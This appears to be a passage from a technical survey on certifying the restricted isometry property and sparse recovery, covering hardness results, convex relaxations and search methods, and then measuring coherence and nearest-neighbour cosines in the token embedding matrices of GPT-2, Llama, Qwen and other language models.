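*Average-case hardness of RIP certification* (Wang, Berthet and Plan, 2016) studies certifiers that never accept a matrix without the RIP but may reject up to a third of random matrices, since a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy for most inputs. A fast certifier of this kind would be valuable because one could draw random matrices until it accepted one. Computing the coherence is such a certifier when d is at least of order k² log n. Random matrices have the RIP once d reaches about k log n, so the open question is whether a fast certifier exists for d between these two values.

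The evidence of hardness comes from the planted clique problem. In a random graph on N vertices, where each pair is joined with probability 1/2, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ N vertices. Choosing t vertices and joining them all to one another plants a clique in this graph. Fast algorithms can detect the planted clique if t is of order √N, but none is known for smaller powers of N, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026). Researchers still rely on the conjecture that none exists. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) uses a strong form of this conjecture to build encryption.

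Koiran and Zouzias convert the graph into a matrix W whose Gram matrix is I + 0.3A/√N, where A is a symmetric matrix with 1 for each joined pair of vertices, −1 for each other pair and 0 on the diagonal. If the graph contains the clique, a unit vector spread evenly over its t vertices has squared length 1 + 0.3(t − 1)/√N after multiplication by W. Without a clique, the positive and negative entries of A largely cancel in every group of t columns, and the squared length of a unit vector supported on those columns changes only by order √(t log N)/√N, so a good enough estimate of δ_t would reveal the clique.

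The ratio of the two errors is about √(t/log N), which limits how well fast algorithms can approximate isometry constants. In *From Reverse Detection–Estimation Gaps to Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation*, Tang, Han and Zhang (2026) optimised the construction and concluded that, if planted cliques are hard to detect, no fast algorithm can approximate δ_k for all matrices to within a factor that grows more slowly than √(k/ln(en/k)). For groups of 20 columns out of 50,257, this expression is only about 1.5, ignoring constant factors, so the theorem rules out little at that size. Both isometry constants in Koiran and Zouzias's construction also tend to zero as the graph grows, and they point out that their results don't rule out a fast test that only separates very small constants from those above 0.1.

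Wang and colleagues showed that certifying restricted isometry is hard for random matrices almost up to the point where the coherence test begins to work, assuming only that it is hard to detect a planted group of vertices with unusually many connections. The group need not be a clique. They draw each matrix entry from the upper or lower half of a distribution, depending on whether two vertices are joined. A random graph then produces an ordinary random matrix, while a dense group produces a block of mostly large entries that stretches some sparse vector too much for restricted isometry to hold. The proof again works only for isometry constants that shrink towards zero.

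Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020) removed that restriction for Gaussian matrices in *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property*. They compare an ordinary Gaussian matrix with one modified by choosing a random K-sparse vector x and removing most of each row's component along x, so that Wx is close to zero. The modified matrix violates the RIP, so a certifier must reject it. Since a certifier must also accept most ordinary Gaussian matrices, it can distinguish the two kinds.

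Ding and colleagues then proved that no polynomial in the matrix entries with degree much smaller than K²/d can reliably distinguish them. Low-degree polynomials include many standard algorithms, such as those that compare leading eigenvalues. If they are representative of all algorithms, certification takes time of about n^(K²/d), apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. The lazy algorithm matches this running time. It is fast up to K of order √d and becomes exponential as K approaches d/log n.

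The assumption that low-degree polynomials are representative of all algorithms has since lost some support. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a general version of the low-degree conjecture for quasi-polynomial-time algorithms, and Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted the standard version for polynomial-time algorithms. Mao concludes that a valid conjecture needs some additional condition. These counterexamples concern other problems and don't provide a faster RIP certifier. The theorem about polynomials and the results based on hidden cliques still hold.

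### What hardness means for one trained matrix

These theorems concern algorithms that must handle families of ever larger matrices. GPT-2's embedding matrix is one fixed input, and complexity theory does not rule out a short proof that it has the RIP at some useful order. The Hadamard dictionary has such a proof, because the number of columns from each basis limits every eigenvalue. Kümmerle and Mixon construct their matrices so that a proof is available. But even algebraic structure may not be enough for a proof. They mention the Paley frame, a highly regular matrix for which Bandeira, Mixon and Moreira could prove the RIP beyond order √d only by assuming an unproved conjecture about a graph.

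Trained weights have no known structure of this kind, so proving the RIP for them would probably take a general-purpose method. The hardness results are a good reason not to expect such a method to work at sparsity levels far above √d. They don't imply that a trained matrix fails the RIP, and failure can still be easy to detect, since one pair of columns with a cosine above 0.707 is enough to prove it.

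The average-case theorems apply even less directly, because they assume independent entries. Ding and colleagues rely on the Gaussian distribution and say that their lower bound doesn't easily extend to other distributions. The disputed range, which runs from √d to d/ln n ignoring constants, is also small at GPT-2's size, from 28 to 71. For 12,288 dimensions, it runs from 111 to about 1,100.

If Ding and colleagues' conjecture holds for this problem, some matrices violate the RIP in a way that no fast search can find. A search that finds no bad columns is then only weak evidence that there are none.

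### Relaxations and their common ceiling

A relaxation replaces the search over supports with an easier optimisation problem whose answer may be too pessimistic but never too optimistic, so the matrix passes if that answer is good enough. The table below compares the main methods for a 768 × 50,257 matrix. The last column gives the largest k that each method could certify for any matrix of this shape when h is exact.

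| Method | Work | What the result provides | Largest k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence or Babel function | 1.26 billion cosines | Upper bound on δ_k | 14 |
| Linear programs | 50,257 programs with about 770 unknowns each | Upper bound on the share in the null space property | 14 |
| Semidefinite program | One program with 1.26 billion unknowns | Lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of any group | 14 |
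| Greedy search | About 77 million operations per step | Lower bound on δ_k | None |
| Random supports | One small eigenvalue problem per support | Lower bound on δ_k | None |

The linear programs test the null space property. For each column i, a linear program finds the largest possible value of vᵢ among all vectors v with Wv = 0 and ‖v‖₁ = 1. If s is the largest of these values, any k entries of such a vector hold at most ks of its ℓ₁ norm, so basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector if ks < 1/2. This is the simplest such test. Wang and colleagues cite more refined ones by Juditsky and Nemirovski and by d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui.

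The earlier coherence proof for basis pursuit showed that s is at most μ/(1 + μ), so the linear programs always certify at least as large a k as coherence does. They can certify a much larger k because s depends only on the vectors that W sends to zero, which no invertible transformation changes. In the earlier example, the columns have a 30% shared component. If the remaining parts rᵢ have absolute cosines of at most 0.05, and the largest positive cosine is 0.05, the raw coherence is 0.335, which guarantees only k = 1. Whitening would lower the coherence to 0.051, which guarantees k = 10. The linear programs certify at least k = 10 from the raw matrix without requiring a choice of T.

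The semidefinite program gives a lower bound on the eigenvalues of every K × K principal submatrix of the Gram matrix. A unit vector x with at most K nonzero entries defines an n × n matrix X with entries xᵢxⱼ. The diagonal of X sums to 1, the absolute values of all its entries sum to at most K, and X has no negative eigenvalues. The squared length ‖Wx‖² is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of X and the Gram matrix. The relaxation minimises this sum over all matrices X with these three properties, including those that don't come from a sparse vector. If the minimum is positive for K = 2k, every set of 2k columns is linearly independent, so Wx determines each k-sparse x uniquely. Storing X takes about as much memory as storing the full Gram matrix, and solving the program takes far more computation than finding the cosines.

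Koiran and Zouzias report that semidefinite tests cannot get past order √d even for matrices that have the RIP up to order d. Wang and colleagues say the same of all the fast tests they list, provided n is at least 2d. One calculation shows why the ceiling in the table is the same for both relaxations. Let P be the n × n matrix that projects vectors onto the null space of W, and suppose W has rank d. The diagonal entries of P sum to n − d, and so do the squares of all its entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of all entries then sum to at most

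(n − d)(1 + 1/ω),

where ω is the Welch bound. For GPT-2's dimensions, 1 + 1/ω is 28.9. On average, a diagonal entry of P therefore holds at least 1/28.9 of the total absolute value in its column. Each nonzero column of P is a vector that W sends to zero, so s is at least 1/28.9 and the linear programs cannot certify k = 15. Moreover, P/(n − d) has all three properties required of X once K reaches 28.9, and its sum with the Gram matrix is zero. The semidefinite program then returns zero or less for K = 30, which is the order needed for k = 15.

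The calculation depends only on the shape of W. The same upper limit applies whether a matrix's isometry constants are excellent or poor, so a failed relaxation at k = 15 provides no information about the matrix.

### Searching for bad supports

Searches for bad groups of columns give bounds in the opposite direction. One useful bound needs only the table of cosines. For each column, take its K − 1 largest absolute cosines with other columns, square them, add them up and take the square root. Let r be the largest result over all columns. For unit columns,

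r ≤ δ_K ≤ μ₁(K − 1) ≤ √(K − 1) r,

where μ₁ is the Babel function. The lower bound holds because r is the length of one column of a K × K Gram matrix minus the identity, and no column of a matrix is longer than the factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The upper bounds come from Gershgorin's theorem and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

In the Hadamard dictionary with one altered column, r is 0.402 for K = 4 and the Babel bound is 0.4625, so a single pass over the cosines nearly determines δ₄. In general, the two can differ by a factor of up to √(K − 1). Tang and colleagues describe fast lower bounds within a factor of √k of the true value. Under the planted-clique assumption, no fast method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor for all matrices.

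The column that attains r and the K − 1 columns closest to it are a natural group to test first. To check whether this group refutes restricted isometry, one can compute the smallest and largest eigenvalues of its Gram matrix and apply the best overall scaling. The scaling is needed because r refers to the unscaled matrix.

A search for a larger eigenvalue starts with a K-sparse vector x, computes WᵀWx, keeps the K entries with the largest absolute values, rescales the result to unit length and repeats. Each round takes about 77 million operations for GPT-2's vocabulary. The search can settle on a group of K columns whose eigenvalue is well below the maximum. Running it from many starting points and keeping the group with the largest eigenvalue helps avoid this.

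Finding small eigenvalues requires a different search, which uses orthogonal matching pursuit to approximate each column wᵢ with K − 1 other columns. If the remaining error has length ρ, the coefficient vector with 1 at position i and the negated coefficients elsewhere has length at least 1, but W maps it to a vector of length ρ. The smallest eigenvalue of that group of columns is therefore at most ρ², and if ρ is zero, the spark is at most K. Running ten steps for each of the 50,257 columns takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations, which is practical on one graphics processor.

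Any defect these searches find is real. Their output is a list of columns, so anyone can verify it, even if the search was heuristic.

### Why random supports cannot certify the property

The worst eigenvalue over many random supports gives a valid lower bound on δ_k, but the bound can be far too low. Suppose a dictionary of 50,257 columns has a single defect, a pair with a cosine of 0.95, so δ₂₀ is at least 0.95. A random support of 20 columns contains both with a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so there is an 86% chance that none of a million random supports contains the pair. If the defect appears only when four particular columns are together, the chance that even a billion random supports all miss it is above 99.99%.

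Testing random sparse vectors instead of eigenvalues is even weaker. If a support contains the bad pair and all 20 coefficients are randomly 1 or −1, the squared length of Wa is 20 + 1.9 or 20 − 1.9, ignoring the other cosines. The relative error is only 9.5%, because the other 18 columns add to the squared length but not to the error. The worst vector, which has an error of 95%, has nonzero coefficients only on the bad pair, and random draws almost never come close to it.

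If a million independently drawn random supports contain no violation, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million supports violate the bound. There are about 4 × 10⁷⁵ supports of 20 columns, so about 10⁷⁰ could still violate it. The result also applies only to the distribution the supports were drawn from. Tokens in real text occur in related groups, which uniform sampling almost never produces, and related tokens are the most likely to have similar columns.

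## Coherence measured in trained embedding and unembedding matrices

Several research groups have computed cosines between the token vectors of trained language models, usually for purposes other than sparse recovery. Most published averages, but the classical theorem depends on the largest absolute cosine, which an average doesn't determine. For the models where the published numbers constrain the largest cosine enough, the theorem guarantees recovery of at most one active token.

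### Averages and the largest cosine

The mean cosine shows whether the columns share a direction. The mean-squared cosine measures typical interference, in which the errors from several active tokens partly cancel. Only the largest absolute cosine, μ, appears in the condition k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

Two dictionaries can have the same mean-squared cosine but different largest absolute cosines. Suppose the first consists of the four coordinate directions in four dimensions and the four columns of a Hadamard matrix, scaled to have entries ±1/2. Each column has an absolute cosine of 1/2 with four others and 0 with the remaining three. The second dictionary contains each coordinate direction twice, so each column has a cosine of 1 with its copy and 0 with the other six. In both dictionaries, the squared cosines of a column with the other seven add up to 1, so the mean-squared cosine is 1/7. But the largest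 absolute cosine is 1/2 in the first and 1 in the second, where even a single active feature cannot be identified because its column has an identical copy.

In 1,024 dimensions, the first construction is the earlier Hadamard dictionary, which guarantees recovery at k = 16. The second, made of duplicates, still guarantees nothing. Both have a mean-squared cosine of 1/2,047, but the Hadamard dictionary has a worse mean absolute cosine, at 0.0156 compared with 0.0005.

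### Output matrices and model width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used such averages to try to explain why a language model's loss, its average prediction error, falls as a power of model size. They propose that a wider model has more room to keep its token vectors apart.

They started with a variant of the toy model from Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency represented in m dimensions. They controlled superposition with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, and with a negative version that pushes each feature's vector towards length 1. With enough ordinary decay, the network stored roughly the m most frequent features and dropped the others, so the loss depended on how often the dropped features occurred. With negative decay, it stored all of them, and the loss fell roughly as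 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions.

An active feature i adds about (wᵢ · wⱼ)² to the loss through every other feature j. Among the features with vectors longer than 1, mostly the frequent ones, the mean-squared cosine was close to the square of the Welch bound, which is about 1/m. The rarer features overlapped more. In some of the networks their mean-squared cosine was around 1, so they were nearly indistinguishable even though the average for the frequent features was good.

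Liu and colleagues then treated tokens as features and examined the output matrices of four families of language models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion), and the four sizes of GPT-2. The only preparation they describe is scaling each token's vector to unit length. They computed the absolute cosine of every pair of vectors and recorded its mean and variance, which together give the mean square. The mean square roughly followed 1/m across the families, but the points were noisy enough that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line. They also measured each model's loss on four text collections and fitted a power law in m, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

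They conclude that language models are in strong superposition and that this is an important cause of loss scaling. Their evidence for strong superposition is that vocabularies are much larger than m and every token's output vector has nonzero length.

The 1/m result is only limited evidence about sparse recovery. The proof of the Welch bound shows that no matrix with so many columns can have a mean-squared cosine much below 1/m, and independent random directions have 1/m on average. The columns of a trained matrix that follows this law are therefore as spread out as random ones, up to a constant factor. The law rules out a shared component of fixed size, because its contribution would not shrink as m grows, but it allows near-duplicates. If every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 had an exact copy, this would add only 0.00002 to the mean-squared cosine, while 1/m is 0.0013 for m = 768.

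The link to the loss also covers only the case k = 1, because Liu and colleagues assume that the final activation points exactly along one token's output vector. They then expand the loss in powers of the overlaps. They count a token as represented if its vector has nonzero length, so two tokens with identical vectors would both count as represented.

GPT-2 fits the law poorly, judging by the figures in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025). GPT-2 uses one matrix for input and output, so Luisto's measurements of its input embeddings also describe its output matrix. In GPT-2 small, the cosines have a mean of 0.270 and a standard deviation of 0.054. In GPT-2 medium, the mean is 0.309 and the standard deviation is 0.047. The mean squared cosine is therefore 0.076 in the small model (58 times 1/m) and 0.098 in the medium model (100 times 1/m), so the wider model has the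 larger value.

### Nearest neighbours in the input embeddings

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) reports the mean of the input-embedding cosines plus two standard deviations for each of 45 open-weight models. This value is above 0.2 in 14 models and between 0.044 and 0.1 in the other 31. Nearly all of the 14 tie their input and output matrices.

Guha calls this number the model's accepted deviation from orthogonality and uses it to estimate how many directions fit into the space. For Llama 2 7B it is 0.0645. In simulations, only about 277 random directions fit into 4,096 dimensions with every pair within that limit. Because the model has 32,000 tokens, Guha infers that training packs directions far better than chance. The comparison is flawed because every pair of random directions must stay within the limit, while the closest token pairs may exceed it. The statistic Guha used is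 about 0.031 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so the trained vectors are less orthogonal than random ones.

In a second simulation, Guha used gradient descent to make the largest cosines in sets of vectors as small as possible. The fitted formula gives a coherence of about 0.025 for 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, which is low enough to guarantee sparse recovery up to k = 20. Random directions would have a coherence of about 0.094, which guarantees recovery only up to k = 5. Ordinary optimisation can therefore find much better dictionaries than random ones when low coherence is the objective, but language models are trained on a different objective.

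Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, come closest to measuring coherence. They were building a language model that generates text by removing noise from token vectors, and needed to know how easily noise turns one token into another. For eight models, they drew 4,096 tokens at random and recorded each one's largest cosine with any other token in the vocabulary. They left out special tokens and rows with no tokenizer entry, and did not subtract the mean.

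The mean-squared cosines below follow from the means and standard deviations of the cosines. The last column gives ½(1 + 1/μ), with the 99th-percentile cosine in place of the coherence μ. The matrix's coherence is at least that large, so its actual ½(1 + 1/μ) is at most the value shown.

| Model | Mean-squared cosine | Nearest neighbour, median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Upper limit on ½(1 + 1/μ) |
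| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00075 | 0.212 | 0.350 | 0.507 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.00075 | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.499 | 1.50 |
| Dream-v0-Instruct-7B | 0.00142 | 0.302 | 0.448 | 0.579 | 1.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00064 | 0.318 | 0.540 | 0.682 | 1.23 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B | 0.00141 | 0.335 | 0.488 | 0.597 | 1.34 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.00262 | 0.420 | 0.585 | 0.676 | 1.24 |
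| LLaDA2.0-mini | 0.00151 | 0.467 | 0.654 | 0.747 | 1.17 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 0.00146 | 0.481 | 0.710 | 0.807 | 1.12 |

The coherence guarantee covers only k = 1 for all eight, provided no two columns are exactly parallel. The Babel function doesn't extend the guarantee, because Jia and colleagues found pairs of columns with cosines above 0.5 in every model, and one such pair makes Tropp's condition fail at k = 2. In LLaDA2.0-mini and Moonlight, some cosines also exceed 0.707, so their raw matrices violate Cai and Zhang's restricted isometry condition for every k.

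These neighbours are much closer than chance would produce. Nemotron has 4,096 dimensions and about 130,000 eligible tokens. If the token vectors pointed in random directions, the cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour would typically be about 0.07, but the measured median is 0.335.

The first and fourth rows show the same effect in real models as the Hadamard example. Llama has a lower mean-squared cosine than Qwen3-8B in the same number of dimensions (4,096), yet its nearest neighbours are closer at every percentile. Guha reports 0.0554 for Llama 3.1 8B, which agrees with the mean and standard deviation that Jia and colleagues found. Mistaking 0.0554 for the coherence would give a guarantee of k = 9 instead of 1.

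We can guarantee recovery for part of the vocabulary by keeping only tokens whose nearest neighbour has a cosine below 1/3. The remaining columns then have coherence below 1/3, which guarantees recovery for k = 2, as long as no pair has a strongly negative cosine. The table doesn't rule out such pairs because it lists only the largest signed cosines. Luisto found no cosines near −1 in 13 older models, but a test would have to check. Somewhat fewer than 90% of tokens qualify in Qwen3-8B, a little over half in Llama, and a minority in Moonlight. These shares are lower limits, because only one token of a close pair has to be removed. For k = 3 the cosines have to be below 1/5, and fewer than half of Qwen3-8B's tokens meet that.

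None of these four studies reports the coherence itself, which is the largest cosine over the whole vocabulary. But the coherence is at least as large as the upper quartile of the cosines, so the quartile can rule out some values of k. In GPT-2 medium, according to Luisto, a quarter of all pairs have a cosine of 0.3365 or more. This is just above 1/3, so the raw matrix has no guarantee beyond k = 1. In GPT-2 small the upper quartile is 0.302, which rules out a guarantee for k = 3 but not for k = 2.

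The nearest-neighbour figures don't apply to separate output matrices, so a model with separate input and output matrices needs a test of each. Guha compared the input and output vectors of the same token in several such models and found them largely orthogonal. The distributions of cosines within the two matrices also differed noticeably.

### A direction that all tokens share

The earliest identified cause of high cosines is a component that nearly all token vectors share. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that word vectors from before the transformer era, such as word2vec and GloVe, have a large mean vector and a few dominant directions. Subtracting the mean and removing those directions consistently improved the vectors' performance on tests of word similarity, analogy and text classification, which suggests that the shared component did little to distinguish words.

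Early transformers have the same property, often more strongly. In the 13 models Luisto examines, released between 2018 and 2020, the mean cosine ranges from 0.023 in RoBERTa base to 0.528 in DistilBERT. GPT-2 small has a mean cosine of 0.270, close to the earlier example in which one component makes up 30% of every column's squared length. Such a matrix fails the coherence test largely because of this shared component, which projection or whitening can remove.

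A shared direction also affects guarantees about typical inputs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' result for random supports assumes a nearly tight dictionary, one whose columns have about the same total squared length along every direction. In GPT-2 small, a mean cosine of 0.270 implies that at least 27% of the columns' total squared length lies along one direction. An even spread over 768 dimensions would put 0.13% along each.

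In the larger open-weight models, this cause has almost disappeared. Jia and colleagues report mean cosines between 0.016 and 0.030. Removing a shared component of 1.6% from Llama's vectors would lower the 90th percentile of its nearest-neighbour cosines only from 0.540 to about 0.532. Subtracting the mean would therefore barely reduce coherence in these matrices. Whitening also rescales the other directions, so it might reduce coherence more, but these studies did not test it.

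Smaller recent models, by contrast, typically have mean cosines of 0.1 or more. Guha reports 0.282 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.252 for Qwen 3 0.6B. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the mean cosine falls from 0.360 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.210 at 3 billion and 0.075 at 7 billion. The 3-billion model uses one tied matrix for input and output (*Probability Signature*, 2025), while the 7-billion model has two. Guha suggests that a single matrix serving both purposes loses the near-orthogonality that separate input embeddings have. But a few tied models have low values and some untied ones have high values, so tying can't be the whole explanation.

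### Spelling variants and related words

Close neighbours are the cause of high coherence that is harder to remove. Guha found that some tokens were the nearest neighbour of more than ten others, mostly variants in capitalisation or word form, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Conceptually related words such as "cat" and "dog" also had raised cosines, though less so.

The Babel function penalises clusters of this kind. In Jia and colleagues' data, a token has on average 0.4 neighbours with a cosine above 0.3 in Qwen3-8B, 1.8 in Llama and 12 in Moonlight. DeepSeek's model, a further-trained version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, has almost the same figures as Qwen3-8B throughout, so the later training seems to have barely changed the geometry of the embeddings.

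*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) took each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted how many perpendicular directions account for 95% of their variance. In GPT-2 medium, tokens with a low count tended to have neighbours with related meanings. A low count matters for sparse recovery because any r + 1 columns confined to r dimensions are linearly dependent, even if no two of them are close. The remaining 5% of the variance can prevent exact dependence, but noise could still make different combinations of the neighbouring tokens hard to tell apart.

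### Tokens that training never reached

Some tokens are in a model's vocabulary but hardly ever appear in its training text. To find them, Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, ranked tokens by signs of under-training in the weights and prompted the model to repeat each of the top 2%. They counted a token as confirmed under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. GPT-2 medium had 49 confirmed tokens, Llama 3 8B had 556 and Gemma 2B had 3,161. Confirmed tokens usually made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary and were typically fragments of usernames, pieces of code and rare foreign words.

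Tokens that never occur in the training text acquire similar vectors in the output matrix. When the correct next token is not i, gradient descent changes token i's vector wᵢ by −ηpᵢh, where η is the step size, pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, and h is the final hidden state. Tokens that never occur receive only updates of this kind, and if the model gives them all similar, tiny probabilities, their updates are nearly the same. If each vector is the sum of a random initial part of length r and a common displacement of length s, the cosine between two of them is about s²/(r² + s²), which is 0.9 when s is three times r and 0.99 when it is ten times r. Weight decay raises the cosine further because it shrinks the initial part while training keeps adding to the displacement.

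In the input matrix of an untied model, by contrast, the vector of a token that never appears in the input gets no gradient, so it either keeps its small initial value or decays towards zero, as Land and Bartolo explain. Decay alone doesn't rotate a vector, so the cosines between these vectors should stay close to those of random directions until the vectors' entries become too small to represent accurately.

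The problem has persisted since these 2024 findings. *From Where Words Come* (2026) finds known untrained entries in all three programming models it analyses: reserved tokens in CodeGemma, unused rows beyond the end of the vocabulary in Qwen 2.5 Coder, and a documented set of unused tokens in StarCoder2. *To See the Unseen* (2026) compares cosines among the 99 deliberately unused tokens of Gemma 3 with those among 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens. The unused tokens were more similar to one another in all four model sizes, and the effect was stronger in models with smaller embedding dimensions.

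Excluding reserved tokens is not enough to restore a recovery guarantee. Jia and colleagues excluded special tokens and rows without a tokenizer entry, and the nearest neighbours among the remaining rows were still far too close to guarantee recovery for k = 2.

### Do similar tokens need separating?

These measurements can be read as evidence against recoverable superposition. If the vectors for two tokens have a cosine of 0.8, a small error in h can cause one to be mistaken for the other, so a model that stores 130,000 tokens this way doesn't separate them all strongly. For example, Gemma's unused tokens all count as represented under Liu and colleagues' nonzero-length criterion, but their vectors have drifted towards a common direction.

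The usual reply is that similar tokens should have similar vectors. Guha argues that meaningful similarity should not count against orthogonality, and that only incidental similarity between unrelated tokens shows how much interference a model tolerates. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) interprets the cosine between two output vectors as how far the model treats the tokens as interchangeable in context. In an example from Liu and colleagues, "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", so training on ordinary text draws their output vectors together.

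This reply has considerable merit when the model must choose one token. Confusing "cat" with "Cat" changes the support of a, so it counts as a complete failure under the classical theorem, yet it changes h very little and may hardly affect the meaning. The network can also still separate tokens whose vectors are close. To make one token 100 times as probable as another, the final activation h must satisfy h · (wᵢ − wⱼ) = 4.6. If both vectors have unit length, the component of h along their difference must be 3.3 when they are perpendicular and 7.3 when their cosine is 0.8. The close pair therefore needs a component about twice as large, which a network can produce if the distinction matters.

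Jia and colleagues added Gaussian noise to single token vectors from Nemotron and checked whether the original token still had the largest cosine with the result. It did half of the time even when the noise was 14.2 times as long as the vector. Their formula predicts a ratio of 14.4 if all the tokens were orthogonal, so the real similarities between tokens reduce the tolerated noise by less than 2% on average. Pairs of similar tokens tolerate less noise. The amount is proportional to √(1 − c), where c is the pair's cosine, so a pair with c = 0.8 tolerates 45% as much as an orthogonal pair.

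The case for ignoring similar pairs is weaker when several tokens are active, because related words are the most likely to occur together. The sum of word vectors for a text about cats may include "cat", "Cat" and "cats", and recovering the words means telling them apart. The earlier calculation for an isolated cluster with a cosine of 0.95 showed that close columns need not prevent this when the data are exact, but noise and errors in h make it harder.

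Unusual combinations are another difficulty. Vompa notes that similar directions for "Christmas" and "December" can help a readout, since each feature reinforces the other, but that a phrase such as "Christmas in July" requires the model to separate the two. *To See the Unseen* provides some evidence that a lack of separation slows learning. Gemma 3 1B needed about 5,000 training steps to reach 90% accuracy on logic problems when the symbols were unused tokens, compared with about 500 when they were adjectives or letters. The similarity of the unused tokens is a plausible cause, although these tokens also lack any prior training.

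Neither Guha's cutoff nor the raw cosine can identify the pairs that are safe to ignore. A cutoff at two standard deviations above the mean excludes the closest few percent of pairs in almost any matrix, whether their similarity is meaningful or accidental. Output cosines also change when the same vector is added to every column, even though this doesn't affect the predictions. The difference wᵢ − wⱼ doesn't change, so its length is a safer measure of how readily the model can distinguish two tokens.

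Token cosines are also a poor guide to the features from which a model may build its token vectors. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the vector for "tie" is a combination of several directions, the most important of them close to words for clothing and for competition records. Suppose that "cat" is the normalised sum of an animal direction and a cat direction, and "dog" is the normalised sum of the same animal direction and a dog direction. If the three feature directions are orthogonal, the two tokens have a cosine of 0.5. The coherence of the token matrix then guarantees recovery for at most k = 1, although the features have a coherence of 0 and any combination of them is recoverable.

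## Testing sparse recovery directly when the guarantees fail

A uniform guarantee must hold for every sparse vector, so one pair of near-duplicate tokens can invalidate it for a vocabulary of 50,000, even though texts containing neither token are unaffected. The share of realistic sparse vectors that a decoder (any method for computing a from h) recovers correctly is often more useful. Several theorems estimate this share for random vectors. For other vectors, one can choose a sparse a, compute h = Wa and check whether the decoder returns a.

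### Almost all vectors instead of all

In the tetrahedron example from the discussion of coherence, recovery is ambiguous only in rare cases. The four unit vectors add up to zero, so w₁ + w₂ = −w₃ − w₄, and uniqueness fails for k = 2. But the plane through w₁ and w₂ meets the plane through w₃ and w₄ only where the coefficients of w₁ and w₂ are equal. It meets the other four planes only along w₁ or w₂, where one coefficient is zero. If the coefficients vary continuously, both cases have probability zero, so h almost surely determines the coefficients.

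Tropp proved a general version in *On the Conditioning of Random Subdictionaries*. Suppose the Gram matrix of the k active columns has no eigenvalue below 1/2, and μ²k < 1/2. Then the projection of any inactive column onto the span of the active ones has length at most √2 · μ√k, which is below 1, so the column lies partly outside that span. Any other set of k columns therefore spans a different subspace, whose overlap with the first has fewer than k dimensions. A continuous random combination of the active columns lies in that overlap with probability zero. For random directions in 768 dimensions with a coherence of 0.221, this result covers well-conditioned supports of up to 10 columns, while the uniform coherence guarantee covers only up to 2.

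The result is useful only if most supports are well conditioned. *Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2013) defines a statistical RIP, which requires at least a fraction 1 − ε of all supports of size k to have a Gram matrix with eigenvalues between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Testing random supports estimates this fraction well, but it can't certify the ordinary RIP.

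Tropp bounded the fraction in terms of the coherence and the norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. ‖W‖² is at least n/d, with equality for a tight frame, whose columns have the same total squared length along every direction. For a tight frame with coherence near 1/√d, most supports are well conditioned up to k of order d/ln d, far beyond the √d of the uniform bound. Tropp acknowledges that the constants are poor. For δ = 1/2, the explicit version of the theorem improves on the uniform bound only above about 10 million dimensions.

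Later work weakened the conditions on the cosines. Tropp (2008), in *Norms of random submatrices and sparse approximation*, required a coherence of only order 1/ln n and a norm close to that of a tight frame. *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries* (2015) combines the coherence with an average of squared cosines. Such averages are of little use for assessing uniform recovery, but they matter for typical supports.

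Some condition on the largest cosines is still necessary. Tropp's example is a dictionary that contains every vector of an orthonormal basis twice. Its norm is as low as possible, yet in 768 dimensions a random set of 46 columns has an even chance of containing some vector and its copy. *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary* (Schnass, 2026) avoids this problem by rejecting every support that contains a pair with a cosine above a chosen cutoff. Most of the remaining supports are well conditioned up to a size of order d/ln n. However, for 50,257 columns and a 1% failure rate, the theorem requires a cutoff below 0.009, which no realistic set of tokens would meet.

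### Random signs

Even if h determines a, a fast decoder may not find it. The earlier condition for a single support S limits the sum of the absolute values of each inactive column's least-squares coefficients. A weaker condition is enough for one particular a. It uses the sum of the coefficients after each is multiplied by the sign of the corresponding entry of a. Basis pursuit succeeds if the absolute value of this sum is below 1 for every inactive column and the active columns are independent.

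In the earlier three-column example, both coefficients for the inactive column were 0.667. They add up to 1.33 if the two active features have the same sign, and to zero if the signs are opposite. The condition therefore holds for w₁ − w₂ but not for w₁ + w₂.

With k random signs, the sum is typically about as large as the length of the coefficient vector, which is at most 2μ√k for a well-conditioned support. Tropp's calculation limits the probability that basis pursuit fails to

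2n exp(−1/(8μ²k)).

For 50,257 columns at the Welch bound and a 1% failure rate, the average-case formula allows k = 6 in 768 dimensions, 34 in 4,096 and 126 in 12,288, compared with 14, 33 and 64 under the uniform guarantee. It is therefore better only in wide models. For a given support, one can replace 2μ√k with the measured length of the longest coefficient vector, which may be much smaller.

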